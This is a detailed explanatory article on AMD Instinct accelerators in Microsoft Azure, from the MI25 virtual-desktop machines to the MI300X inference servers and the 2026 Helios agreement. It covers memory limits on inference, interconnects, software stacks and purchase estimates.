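# AMD Instinct accelerators in Microsoft Azure, from the MI25 to the 2026 Helios agreement

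## Accelerators, racks and cloud virtual machines

AMD Instinct is AMD's line of data-centre chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and scientific computing. Microsoft has run Instinct chips in Azure, its cloud-computing business, since 2019. It used them first for virtual desktops, later to train AI models, and then to run OpenAI's models and its own Copilot assistants. In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to deploy Helios, AMD's first system in which a whole cabinet of these chips works as one machine. AMD has a much smaller share of the market for such chips than Nvidia. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), a review of the field, cites a projection that Nvidia will hold 70 to 75% of the market through the decade.

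### What an accelerator does, and why memory limits it

An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of an AI model in thousands of parallel streams. This arithmetic is mostly multiplication and addition on very large tables of numbers. AMD's and Nvidia's accelerators evolved from graphics processors, so engineers still call them GPUs. An ordinary processor (CPU) in the same server sends them work.

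A language model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers fixed by training. Running the model to answer requests is called inference, and it has two phases. In the first, prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt in one pass, and its arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the steps cannot run in parallel. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) calls decode "memory bound". At every step the accelerator has to fetch the weights again, and it does very little arithmetic with each one.

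A large model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, far more than the 192 MB of shared cache on AMD's newest accelerator, the MI455X. The accelerator stores them in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor in the same package. According to Ma and Patterson, a 48 GB stack of current HBM delivers about 1,640 GB a second, while a 64 GB module of ordinary server memory delivers 51 GB a second. But HBM is expensive, and its price per gigabyte rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025.

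It matters both how much HBM an accelerator has and how fast the chip can read it. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each, or 140 GB. The model fits on one AMD MI300X, which has 192 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 5.3 TB a second, according to AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC*. Nvidia's H100 of the same period has 80 GB, so the model needs two. To produce one token, the MI300X must read all 140 GB, which takes about 26 milliseconds. A single user therefore gets at most 38 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic.

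AMD rates the MI300X at about 1,307 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Each weight takes up two bytes and needs one multiplication and one addition per token, so weights arriving at 5.3 TB a second require only 5.3 trillion operations a second, about 0.4% of the rated speed.

Operators have two main ways around this limit. They can store the weights in fewer bits. At 8 bits the same model shrinks to 70 GB and the ceiling doubles, at some risk to accuracy. They can also batch requests, reading the weights once to generate the next token for many users. By the same calculation, the batch would have to reach roughly 250 before arithmetic became the bottleneck for the weights. But each user also needs a key-value cache, the model's working data about the conversation so far, which the chip must hold in HBM and read at each step. For a 70-billion-weight Llama model, Patel and Singh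 put the cache at 1.3 GB for a context of 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for 128,000. Once the MI300X has loaded the weights at 16 bits, it has 52 GB left, enough for nearly forty of the shorter conversations or one of the longer ones. More spare memory allows a bigger batch, and so more tokens per second across all users.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which makes the capacity problem worse. It replaces a model's big blocks of weights with many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Mixtral 8×7B, an early open example, has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion for any one token. This saves arithmetic but not memory, because the next token may go to any expert, so all of them have to stay loaded. *BOOST* (2026) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 has 670 GB of weights and needs another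 1 GB of cache for each user with a context of 32,000 tokens. No single AMD accelerator can hold that much, not even the MI455X, which has 432 GB.

The operator has to spread a mixture-of-experts model's experts over several accelerators. At each mixture-of-experts layer, every token's data goes to the chips that hold its experts, and the results come back. *AMD Advancing AI* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes this pattern, called all-to-all, as the most communication-intensive operation in such models, for both training and inference. The links between accelerators now matter about as much as the accelerators themselves.

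### Scale-up and scale-out

The fastest of those links let a group of accelerators, called a scale-up domain, share memory and work almost as one chip. A slower network, called the scale-out network, connects these domains to each other.

In Azure's MI300X machines, the domain is a single server with eight accelerators, and each accelerator has about nine times as much bandwidth within the server as it has to other servers. Inside the server, seven links connect it directly to the other accelerators. AMD rates each link at 128 GB/s, for a total of 896 GB/s counting both directions, or 448 GB/s each way. For traffic to other servers, Microsoft's *ND MI300X v5 series* specifies one 400 Gb/s connection per accelerator over InfiniBand, a type of network for supercomputers. That figure is in bits and counts one direction, so it equals 50 GB/s each way. Nvidia makes the InfiniBand equipment, so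 even Azure's AMD machines contain Nvidia parts.

The ratio holds only when an accelerator uses all seven links at once. The direct link between any two chips in the server carries 64 GB/s each way, barely more than the InfiniBand connection. But all-to-all traffic does use every link, which is why mixture-of-experts models gain so much from staying inside one domain. Ma and Patterson point out that the messages in decode are small and frequent, so latency can matter more than bandwidth.

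A rack is a cabinet that holds servers in a data centre, and filling one with accelerators does not enlarge the domain. AMD marketed a rack of 128 MI355X accelerators as "rack scale", a label Chen and colleagues criticise because the rack held sixteen ordinary eight-accelerator servers and therefore sixteen domains. In a true rack-scale system, such as Helios with its 72 accelerators, one domain spans every accelerator in the rack.

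### ROCm and CUDA

Programs for accelerators consist of kernels, routines that run across thousands of threads at once. CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for writing and running kernels, and ROCm is AMD's open-source counterpart. Each includes compilers, libraries of ready-made kernels and a library that handles communication between accelerators (NCCL for Nvidia, RCCL for AMD). Code written directly for CUDA does not run on an AMD accelerator without changes.

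Most developers write in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls CUDA or ROCm underneath, and they may never notice the difference. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, moved its models to Azure's MI300X machines without changing any code, according to Charest (2024), in *Introducing the new Azure AI infrastructure VM series ND MI300X v5*, a Microsoft announcement. That shows the models ran, but it is weaker evidence of their speed, because Charest compares the MI300X only with AMD's previous chip. But anyone who serves a model to millions of people will want kernels tuned to the particular accelerator, and they must be retuned for each new one.

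### Two uses in a cloud, and how to read an Azure name

Microsoft uses the MI300X for its own services and also rents it to customers. Charest writes that Microsoft built the MI300X machines for the production workloads of its own AI services, where they ran GPT-4 Turbo and parts of Copilot. Microsoft opened the machines to customers in the same announcement.

Customers rent virtual machines (VMs), which are computers that software creates within a physical server. A VM series is a group of VMs that run on the same type of hardware. Each VM in the MI300X series has all eight of the server's accelerators, 96 processor cores and 1,850 GiB of ordinary memory, so the customer is in effect renting a whole server.

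For its own services, Microsoft has to port and tune only a handful of models, and it can do this once for all the traffic, whereas each rental customer brings its own code and has to decide whether moving it to AMD is worth the work. Anyone can look up which VM series Azure offers, but few people outside Microsoft know how many accelerators run Copilot. Azure may also use chips that its catalogue doesn't list, and may have only a few of some chips it lists.

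Microsoft's *Azure virtual machine sizes naming conventions* sets out the pattern for names in the catalogue. In "ND MI300X v5", N is the family of machines with GPUs, D is its branch for deep learning, and MI300X is the accelerator. Names beginning with NV belong to the branch for graphics and virtual desktops. The version number, v5, refers to Azure's generation, not AMD's, and Microsoft's *ND family* also lists an ND H100 v5 with Nvidia accelerators. That page describes the whole family as "equipped with NVIDIA GPUs", although it includes the AMD series. Names for individual sizes within a series also give the number of virtual processor cores and some lower-case letters for features.

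An "a" in the name of an Azure virtual machine size means that the CPU comes from AMD, regardless of who made the accelerator. NC4as_T4_v3 has an AMD processor and an Nvidia T4, while the MI300X series has Intel processors and AMD accelerators. Some older names, such as NV16as_v4, don't include the accelerator because Azure began adding it only with series launched from the third quarter of 2020.

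### Why buy from a second supplier

The most obvious reason is price. In June 2025, the analysts Chen and colleagues estimated that an MI355X cost 33% less to own and run than an accelerator in Nvidia's comparable eight-chip server, the HGX B200. But buyers care about cost per unit of work, so an estimate of cost per chip is decisive only where the two chips do similar amounts of work. Chen and colleagues thought this was true for small and medium models but not for the largest.

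Bargaining power is harder to measure and may be worth more. A cloud provider usually needs working software for AMD's chips before it can turn down an Nvidia quote. It can benefit even if it buys few AMD chips, because any discount applies to its much larger Nvidia order. A dominant supplier may also start to compete with its customers. In 2025 Nvidia launched DGX Lepton, a marketplace that lets users shift work between clouds, and several smaller cloud providers feared it would make them interchangeable. Chen and colleagues report that some began to reconsider their reliance on one vendor.

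AMD's accelerators also provide extra capacity when Nvidia cannot deliver enough. They do not help much when high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce, because both companies need it. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency analysis that found an HBM shortage from 2025 and expected it to last at least until the end of 2027.

Running two kinds of machine also has disadvantages. Engineers have to port and tune the kernels, then test more than whether the model starts. The MI355X and Nvidia's chips of the same generation, for example, handle 4-bit numbers differently. AMD's format applies one scaling factor to each block of 32 values, while Nvidia's own format uses blocks of 16. Developers of open inference software told Chen and colleagues that Nvidia's format preserved a model's quality much better, although extra software techniques might close the gap. A cloud provider that serves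 one model on both chips has to make sure that users get equally good answers from each. It also has to stock two sets of spare parts and train technicians on both, and it has less freedom to move work when one pool of machines is full.

Most of these costs are nearly the same for a thousand accelerators as for a hundred thousand. A small order from a second supplier is therefore poor value in itself, and makes sense mainly as preparation for a large order or as leverage over the first supplier. The costs also recur, at least partly, with each new generation of chips.

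### The Instinct generations

Memory per accelerator slightly more than doubled between the MI300X and the MI455X. Memory per scale-up domain, the group of accelerators that work together, rose about twentyfold, from 1.5 TB to 31 TB, because the domain also grew from 8 accelerators to 72.

The years below are AMD's launch years, and Azure deployed the accelerators later. The MI25 was a single add-in card, and AMD's *Instinct™ MI25 Drivers and Downloads* lists no direct connections to other accelerators. For the MI200 series, AMD published designs that linked four or eight MI250s, typically four. Some early coverage of the MI325X, including AnandTech's *AMD Plans Massive Memory Instinct MI325X for Q4'24*, gives its memory as 288 GB, but AMD had reduced that to 256 GB by the time DatacenterDynamics published *AMD details Instinct MI325X GPU with 256GB of HBM3E*.

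| Accelerator | Year | Memory per accelerator | Accelerators in a scale-up domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI25 | 2017 | 16 GB | 1 |
| MI200 series | 2021 | 64 GB (MI210) or 128 GB (MI250, MI250X) | usually 4, up to 8 |
| MI300X | 2023 | 192 GB | 8 |
| MI325X | 2024 | 256 GB | 8 |
| MI355X | 2025 | 288 GB | 8 |
| MI455X | 2026 | 432 GB | 72 |

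## The first Instinct chips in Azure: MI25 and MI200, 2019 to 2022

AMD launched the MI25 in 2017 as a card for machine learning, but Azure used it to render virtual desktops. These are Windows PCs that run in the data centre and send their picture over the network to the user's own device. In 2019 Microsoft announced NVv4, a series of virtual machines for this purpose that it rents out with all or part of an MI25. The series became generally available in March 2020, at first in two American regions and one European one.

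### Why customers wanted part of a GPU

An office worker's PC needs a little graphics power and an engineer's needs a lot. Azure could serve only the engineer well. In its 2019 announcement, Microsoft conceded that its smallest machine with a GPU came with a whole one, plus more processor cores and memory than a desk worker needs. In the original NV series, the smallest machine had 6 virtual processor cores, 56 GiB of memory and half of an Nvidia Tesla M60 card. (The M60 carries two GPUs, so half a card is one whole GPU.)

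Several people can also log in to one large machine and share its GPU. This is cheap, and Microsoft thought it suited some customers. Others wanted a separate virtual machine for each person, to keep users' data apart or to stop one person's rendering job from slowing down everyone else. To serve them, Azure had to divide one GPU among several virtual machines.

In the launch announcement, Andy Knauf, chief information officer of Mead & Hunt, said a fraction of an MI25 was "just right" for staff using Office and Adobe's design tools. A launch testimonial is weak evidence of demand, but it shows the kind of user Microsoft had in mind.

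### How SR-IOV splits one MI25

A GPU normally takes orders from one driver in one operating system. The hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines, can give the whole GPU to one of them. It can also sit in the middle and relay commands from several, which slows them all down. SR-IOV (single-root input/output virtualisation) is an industry standard that moves the job of sharing into the device. AMD's version for GPUs is MxGPU, and on the MI25 it works roughly like this:

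1. A driver on the host server tells the GPU how many shares to create. The GPU then appears to the server as several devices: a "physical function", which the host keeps for management, and up to eight "virtual functions".
2. The GPU reserves a fixed block of its 16 GB of memory for each virtual function. With eight shares, each block is 2 GB.
3. The hypervisor attaches one virtual function to each virtual machine. Windows loads AMD's guest driver there and treats the virtual function as an ordinary graphics card.
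4. Programs send their drawing commands through that driver straight to the GPU. The server's address-translation hardware stops each virtual function from reaching another machine's memory.
5. The virtual machines take turns on the GPU's arithmetic units, in short slices of time.

Microsoft described Azure as the first public cloud to partition GPUs with SR-IOV. The hardware enforces the boundaries between partitions, so Microsoft could promise both security and predictable performance. But a user with 2 GB cannot borrow a neighbour's idle memory, whereas people sharing one large machine can.

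The series has four sizes, as Microsoft lists them in its specifications:

| Size | Share of the MI25 | GPU memory | Virtual processor cores | Ordinary memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV4as_v4 | 1/8 | 2 GB | 4 | 14 GiB |
| NV8as_v4 | 1/4 | 4 GB | 8 | 28 GiB |
| NV16as_v4 | 1/2 | 8 GB | 16 | 56 GiB |
| NV32as_v4 | whole | 16 GB | 32 | 112 GiB |

Each size has twice the GPU share, processor cores and memory of the one below it. Eight of the smallest machines therefore use the same number of cores and amount of memory as one of the largest, so Azure could sell an MI25 in eighths without leaving cores or memory unused. The network allowance also doubles with each size, from 1 to 8 Gb/s, although the 2019 announcement listed 50 Gb/s for every size.

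NVv4 was a poor way to start AI programming on AMD, because ROCm ran only on Linux in 2020. At launch Microsoft promised Linux support for NVv4 "soon", but its specifications still list Windows as the only guest operating system.

### Retirement and replacement

Microsoft set 30 September 2026 as the retirement date for NVv4 and directs customers to either of two newer series. NVads V710 v5 uses AMD's Radeon Pro V710, and NVads A10 v5 uses Nvidia's A10. Both let customers rent part of a GPU, starting at one sixth. NVv4 had introduced fractional GPUs to Azure with the Instinct MI25.

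The V710 belongs to AMD's line for professional graphics. A newer Instinct chip would not have worked, because AMD removed the graphics hardware from the Instinct line starting with the MI100 in 2020. The V710 has 28 GB of memory. In Microsoft's internal tests of desktop and rendering programs, machines with a whole V710 were up to 2.5 times as fast as those with a whole MI25 (Charest, 2025, *Introducing NVads V710 v5 series VMs*). The V710 machines also run Linux and ROCm, and Microsoft markets them for small language models as well as desktops.

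### The MI200 announcement of May 2022

Microsoft was meanwhile trying out AMD's chips for AI, mostly out of public view. It had built clusters of the MI50 and the MI100, the generations between the MI25 and the MI200, to tune the training and running of large models on ROCm. *Azure announces new AI optimized VM series featuring AMD’s flagship MI300X GPU* (Charest, 2023) describes this work in retrospect, but dates the clusters only to "years ago" and doesn't give their size.

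The first public commitment came on 26 May 2022, when AMD (2022) announced that Microsoft was using MI200 accelerators for large-scale AI training. Eric Boyd, the Microsoft vice president in charge of Azure AI, called Azure the first public cloud to deploy clusters of them for that purpose. AMD wrote in its headline that Azure had "adopted" the chip, but Boyd described its use more modestly, saying that Microsoft had started testing it with its own AI workloads and was seeing "great performance". He did not name a model, give a speed or compare the chip with the Nvidia accelerators Azure already had. Wilson, in *Microsoft Azure Upgraded To AMD Instinct MI200 GPU Clusters*, quotes nearly the same words from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technical officer, again without figures.

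### The chip

Azure used the MI250X, the top model of the MI200 series. Its two dies have 58 billion transistors in total and sit side by side in one module with 128 GB of HBM. The module follows an open industry standard, OAM, and a large server typically holds eight modules, according to AnandTech's *AMD’s Instinct MI250X*.

Software treats each of the two dies as a separate GPU with its own 64 GB of memory, so a model that needs 100 GB has to be split even within a single module. GPU counts are also ambiguous, because they can refer to dies or modules. *FinGPT* (2023), on a set of Finnish language models, reports training on "up to 1536 GPUs", which were 768 MI250X modules.

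By AMD's figures, which Wilson reports, the MI250X had nearly five times the performance of Nvidia's A100 on the 64-bit numbers used in scientific computing, but at most 20% more on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. Microsoft has published no measurements from Azure, but researchers have published some from Frontier, an American government supercomputer that uses the same chip. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which describes training a language model on Frontier, gives a nominal speed of 192 trillion operations a second per die. A single large matrix multiplication reached 125 trillion. The full training job, on 4,096 dies, ran at 52 to 64 trillion per die, or about 30% of the nominal speed. The team first had to write its own communication code to get around a serious problem with AMD's interconnect.

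That model had an unusual design and Frontier's network differs from Azure's, so the same percentages may not hold for Microsoft. But the team was using software from late 2024, more than two years after Boyd spoke of great performance, so Microsoft's engineers probably had to work for whatever performance they saw in 2022.

### The PyTorch work

Most of that work was on software. In the same announcement, Microsoft committed to working with AMD and the core developers of the PyTorch framework so that PyTorch programs would run well on Instinct chips. PyTorch's support for ROCm moved from beta to stable in version 1.12, released in June 2022. According to PyTorch (2023), a post on the framework's blog, developers could now install the ROCm version without first setting up a special software container, and automatic tests checked every change to PyTorch's code on ROCm as well. Before those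 tests, a change written for Nvidia chips could break AMD support without anyone noticing.

It is hard to say how much of this was Microsoft's work. The post thanks Microsoft for AMD support in ONNX Runtime, a Microsoft program that runs trained models, and uses Microsoft's SuperBench tests to measure speed. It credits the work on PyTorch itself to AMD, Meta and the wider PyTorch community. The SuperBench results, from tests run by AMD, show large gains from the MI100 to the MI200. However, AMD changed the chip, the ROCm version and the PyTorch version together, so the results do not isolate the effect of the software work.

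Microsoft's clearer contribution was to its own tools. By November 2023, according to Charest, its ONNX Runtime, DeepSpeed and MSCCL all supported AMD's accelerators. DeepSpeed spreads the training of a large model over many GPUs, and MSCCL handles communication between them. The Finnish team used an adapted version of DeepSpeed and PyTorch for ROCm on its MI250X machines, though it had to convert some CUDA kernels.

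By 2024 there was good evidence that the basic stack worked. Researchers trained *OLMo* (2024), an open language model, on MI250X accelerators in one data centre and separately on Nvidia A100s in another. After two trillion tokens, the two versions scored almost identically on their tests, which suggests that the AMD machines were doing the arithmetic correctly. The comparison does not measure relative speed, because the AMD cluster used up to 1,024 modules and the Nvidia cluster used 216 A100s.

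### How large the cluster was

In 2022, neither company disclosed the size of the clusters. Microsoft later entered one of them, Explorer, in TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, and it placed 11th in June 2023. Explorer reached 54 petaflops (54 thousand trillion operations a second) on a test that solves a huge system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Charest calls it the top cloud supercomputer at the time.

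The entry does not list how many accelerators Explorer has, but the number can be calculated from its "core" count. For machines like this, TOP500 adds the processor cores to the GPUs' compute units, and an MI250X has 220 of those units. A server with 96 processor cores and eight MI250X accelerators therefore counts as 1,856 cores. Explorer's total of 445,440 cores equals exactly 240 such servers, or 1,920 accelerators, with about 246 TB of HBM in total.

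Explorer was a substantial machine but not a large commitment by Azure's standards. Wilson reports that in May 2022 Meta planned to use a reserved Azure cluster of 5,400 Nvidia A100s, nearly three times as many accelerators as Explorer had. Explorer looks larger next to other AMD systems. Its 3,840 dies come close to the 4,096 used in the Frontier job, which the team there believed might be the largest completed language model training run on AMD hardware by number of devices.

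TOP500 gives 2023 as Explorer's year of installation, so Explorer may not have been Microsoft's only MI200 cluster, and the one under test in 2022 may have been much smaller. Explorer was still on the list in November 2025, according to TOP500's *Microsoft Azure*, but this is weak evidence that it was still running, because a system can stay on the list with an old result.

### Who used it

Outside customers almost certainly could not rent the MI200 as an ordinary VM series. The VM existed, and TOP500 lists it as ND96_amsr_MI200_v4, a name that follows the usual Azure pattern, but Microsoft does not seem to have announced a price or a public preview for it. *Azure ND MI200 v4*, an entry in Glenn Lockwood's online notes on supercomputing, reaches the same conclusion but qualifies it with "I don't think". When AMD made its announcement, Wilson noted that it was not publicly known whether Microsoft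 would give customers access to the chips or keep them for internal work.

Microsoft has not explained the decision, but timing is one plausible reason. Explorer entered the rankings only five months before Microsoft announced machines with the MI300X. According to Microsoft, Hugging Face got two to three times the MI250's performance on the newer chip.

Microsoft used the MI200 for more than the testing that Boyd described. Charest writes that by November 2023 the company had been running "several internal production workloads" on the cluster, but does not identify them. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's models were among them.

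*Retentive Network* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, July 2023), a paper from Microsoft Research and Tsinghua University, documents one research use of the MI200. It proposes a language-model design that replaces the growing key-value cache with a fixed-size working state. Sun, Dong and colleagues trained models of 1.3, 2.7 and 6.7 billion weights on 512 "AMD MI200 GPUs", each model on 100 billion tokens. The paper does not specify whether those GPUs were in Azure, or whether the count refers to modules or dies.

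Even the largest of these runs was small. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, or about 4 × 10²¹ for this model. If each of the 512 GPUs was a single die and ran at the speeds of the Frontier job, they would have finished in about a day and a half. A run of that length is a fair test of whether researchers can get work done on a chip, but not of whether the chip can train a frontier model over several months.

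At the end of 2022, Azure customers could rent an Instinct chip for graphics but not for large-scale AI. Microsoft was using the MI200 only internally, at first as a trial, and did not yet know whether customers would move their AI code to AMD.

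## The MI300X in Azure, 2023 to 2024

Microsoft announced the ND MI300X v5 series, its first Instinct machines for outside AI customers, on 15 November 2023, three weeks before AMD launched the MI300X itself. The series became generally available six months later. By then Microsoft was already using it to run OpenAI's models for its own services.

### From announcement to general sale

Microsoft made the November announcement at Ignite, its annual conference, and offered customers "early access" without explaining how to get it. A commenter on Charest's post could not find the machines in the Azure portal and asked for a link.

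The preview, a trial period before regular sale, began on 6 December. Kevin Scott of Microsoft and Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, announced it at an AMD event. In *Azure previews ND MI300X v5 optimized for demanding AI and HPC workloads*, Charest (2023) warned that availability would be limited at first and asked interested customers to join a queue.

Microsoft made its MI300X machines generally available on 21 May 2024, during its Build conference. Any Azure customer could then order them on normal terms, subject to capacity. Microsoft said it was the first cloud provider to make the MI300X generally available.

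### The machine

An ND MI300X v5 is largely an ND H100 v5, Azure's Nvidia server of the same period, with a different accelerator board. According to Lockwood's *Azure ND MI300X v5*, Microsoft kept the server and replaced Nvidia's eight-GPU board with one that takes eight accelerators in the open OAM format. The Intel processors and Nvidia InfiniBand adapters stayed the same. This probably made AMD much cheaper to add as a second supplier, because Azure's technicians already knew most of the machine and the network needed no redesign.

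| | Per accelerator | Per machine |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 192 GB | 1,536 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 5.3 TB/s | about 42 TB/s |
| InfiniBand to other servers | 400 Gb/s | 3.2 Tb/s |
| Connection to the server's CPUs | 64 GB/s | 512 GB/s |

The InfiniBand adapters can move data directly to and from an accelerator's memory, bypassing the CPU. Microsoft says customers can connect thousands of accelerators this way. Each machine also has 28 TB of local flash storage, which helps because remote disks deliver at most 1.2 GB a second. Loading an 810 GB model from them would take over eleven minutes.

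Microsoft's announcements are confusing about memory bandwidth. In the post on general availability, Charest writes that each virtual machine has 1.5 TB of HBM and 5.3 TB/s of bandwidth, as if all eight accelerators shared that speed. In fact 5.3 TB/s is the bandwidth of a single MI300X. AMD's data sheet gives it alongside the 192 GB of one chip, and a footnote to AMD's launch announcement, which a distributor reposted as ASBIS's *AMD Delivers Leadership Portfolio of Data Center AI Solutions*, has the calculation. The memory bus is 8,192 bits wide and carries 5.2 gigabits a second on each line:

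8,192 × 5.2 ÷ 8 = 5,325 GB/s

Other Microsoft posts give 5.2 TB/s. That small discrepancy hardly matters, but the factor of eight does.

### Fitting a 405-billion-weight model

Microsoft's main selling point was that customers could run larger models on fewer accelerators. For example, Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released two months after the machines went on sale, needs 810 GB for its weights at 16 bits. That fits in the 1,536 GB of eight MI300Xs but not in the 640 GB of eight H100s. Outsiders can't do the same calculation for GPT-4, the model Microsoft cared about most, because OpenAI has not published its size.

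| Eight-accelerator server | Total HBM | Left over at 16 bits | Left over at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 640 GB | does not fit | 235 GB |
| H200 (Nvidia's larger-memory successor) | 1,128 GB | 318 GB | 723 GB |
| MI300X | 1,536 GB | 726 GB | 1,131 GB |

The leftover memory holds the users' key-value caches. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token, which comes to about 0.5 MB per token at 16 bits. A conversation of 4,000 tokens needs about 2 GB, and one of 128,000 tokens needs 66 GB. The 726 GB left on the MI300X machine could hold roughly 350 of the short conversations or 10 of the long ones, though the serving software also takes some of that memory.

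At 42 TB/s, the eight accelerators need 19 milliseconds to read all 810 GB for each token, which limits a single user to about 52 tokens a second. If the whole machine had only 5.3 TB/s of bandwidth, the limit would be 6 to 7 tokens a second, about as fast as a person reads.

An operator with H100s can either use two servers or store the weights at 8 bits. Using two servers means sixteen accelerators, with some traffic over the slower network between the servers. Sixteen H100s can read memory faster in total than eight MI300Xs, but an operator who needs only the capacity still pays for a second server. At 8 bits, the model fits in one H100 server with memory left over.

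Microsoft itself seems to have used weights smaller than 16 bits when Nagarkatte, one of its product managers, compared Azure's H100 and H200 machines on Llama 3.1 405B, using eight accelerators of each kind. Nagarkatte doesn't state the precision, but 16-bit weights would not have fitted on the H100s. The H200s had enough memory to triple the batch size, from 32 requests to 96, but throughput rose by at most 35%. The test used prompts of 128 tokens and answers of only 8, so most of the work was prefill, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. More memory should help more with the long answers of a chatbot.

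Other companies did use the MI300X for Llama 3.1 405B. Oracle's *Serving Llama 3.1 405B model with AMD MI300X GPUs* covers benchmarks on a single server that also has eight MI300X accelerators. In its review of the year, AMD (2024) describes the MI300X as Meta's "exclusive inferencing solution" for the model.

DeepSeek R1 is a better example from Azure because DeepSeek published its 671 billion weights mostly at 8 bits, so an H100 owner could shrink the model further only by going below its original precision. Vanzo, Mazor and Lopez (2025), in *Running DeepSeek-R1 on a single NDv5 MI300X VM*, put its size at about 642 GB, slightly more than the total memory of eight H100s before any conversation begins. On one MI300X machine, it takes up less than half the memory. Their instructions for Azure customers include combining the eight local flash drives into one fast disk to store the model.

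### What Microsoft ran on it

Most public information about Microsoft's own use of the MI300X comes from announcements that Microsoft and AMD made on 21 May 2024. The announcements describe production use for inference, and none mentions training an OpenAI model on the machines.

Charest wrote that Microsoft had optimised GPT-4 Turbo for them. Victor Peng, AMD's president, went further in AMD's (2024) announcement, saying the MI300X was "powering the Azure OpenAI Chat GPT 3.5 and 4 services". He probably meant Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft's customers use OpenAI's models in their own programs, rather than ChatGPT, OpenAI's own app. The rest of the announcement refers to that service and names the models as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

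The evidence that Copilot used AMD chips is a statement in Charest's post by Jason Henderson, a Microsoft vice president for Office 365 products. Henderson reported "impressive performance results" for Copilot and described the machines as part of the infrastructure behind Copilot chat, Copilot in Word and Copilot in Teams meetings. That infrastructure also contained many more Nvidia accelerators. His statement is good evidence, but it does not show how many of Copilot's requests the AMD chips handled or whether all three features ran on them.

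Microsoft's *Unleashing innovation* (2024) promised "unprecedented cost-performance" for running models like GPT-4, and AMD claimed "leading price/performance" on the same kind of work. Neither company gave a figure or named the chip it was comparing with. The claims are plausible, since decode depends on memory and the MI300X had more and faster memory than the H100. But cost-performance also depends on the price Microsoft paid and how well its engineers had tuned the kernels, and both are private.

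The only performance figure in the announcements is Hugging Face's two- to threefold gain over the MI250. This is weak evidence of better software, because the hardware alone could explain it. On paper, the MI300X reads memory about 1.6 times as fast as the MI250 and does 16-bit arithmetic about 3.6 times as fast, so a workload that mixes decode and prefill should speed up by a factor between those two.

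Hugging Face's experience is a more useful measure of the work involved in porting. Hugging Face needed a month to port its models, according to AMD, although Charest says it changed no code. A month is quick for a library of that size, but Hugging Face had direct help from AMD and Microsoft, which an ordinary customer could not count on.

### The customers who could not get one

At launch Microsoft offered the machines in two regions, Canada Central and Sweden Central, but some customers could not rent them even there. AMD's announcement mentions only Canada Central.

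Azure customers need quota, an allowance of processor cores for each family of virtual machines, and a single MI300X machine takes 96 cores. In the comments on Charest's post, two readers quoted Microsoft's refusals of their quota requests, one for Canada Central and one for Sweden Central. Both refusals cited high demand for virtual machines in the region, in almost the same words. A third reader could see only Nvidia GPUs in Sweden Central. Two others pointed to TensorWave, a smaller cloud company, and one of them had rented MI300Xs there.

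The complaints also appeared on Microsoft's question-and-answer site. In *Are the ND96isr_MI300X_v5 Actually available*, McMinn wanted one machine to test some code but found only the H100 version in the list.

We can't tell from a handful of complaints how many customers Microsoft refused, and people who got their machines had little reason to comment. The replies also cite demand for virtual machines in general, which is a stock phrase. Still, they are what one would expect if Microsoft kept most of the MI300Xs for itself, since it couldn't use a machine rented to an outside customer for Copilot or the OpenAI service. *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (Confino, 2024) reports that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast that December that the company had been "definitely constrained" in its supply of chips in 2024.

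This was a drawback for AMD even though Microsoft had paid for the chips. Developers who cannot rent a chip do not port their code to it, and a small team that needs one machine for a test is unlikely to wait months in a queue when H100s are on offer.

### How many Microsoft bought

Neither AMD nor Microsoft has disclosed how many MI300Xs Microsoft bought. heise's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* reports the best-known estimates, which come from the research firm Omdia via the Financial Times. They cover 2024 purchases of AMD's MI300 chips and Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200.

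| Buyer | Nvidia Hopper | AMD MI300 | AMD's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 96,000 | 17% |
| Meta | 224,000 | 173,000 | 44% |

About one in six of the accelerators in Microsoft's row came from AMD. That is enough for 12,000 eight-accelerator servers, and fifty times the size of Explorer, Microsoft's MI200 cluster.

AMD's share is larger when measured by memory, arguably the better measure for inference. The 96,000 chips have about 18 petabytes of HBM. Microsoft's Hopper chips have between 39 and 68 petabytes, depending on how many were H100s and how many H200s, so AMD supplied between a fifth and a third of the combined memory. The chip count excludes Microsoft's own Maia accelerators. Omdia estimated that Microsoft had put 200,000 of them into operation, and including them all would reduce AMD's share of the chips to about one in eight.

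By Omdia's estimates, Meta bought about 50% of all MI300X chips sold in 2024, Microsoft about 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, uses these figures with reservations. It thinks it would be unusual for two customers to buy 80% of a product, and treats the Meta and Microsoft shares as high-end estimates from a single source. It still accepts them as evidence that the two companies were AMD's biggest customers.

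Omdia may also have counted too few Nvidia chips. Its total is well below Epoch AI's, possibly because it covers only part of the year. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hopper chips in 2024. If Microsoft's share of the chips was also 21%, it bought nearly 570,000, and AMD's share drops to about one in seven. Both corrections lower AMD's share, so one in six is more likely to be too high than too low.

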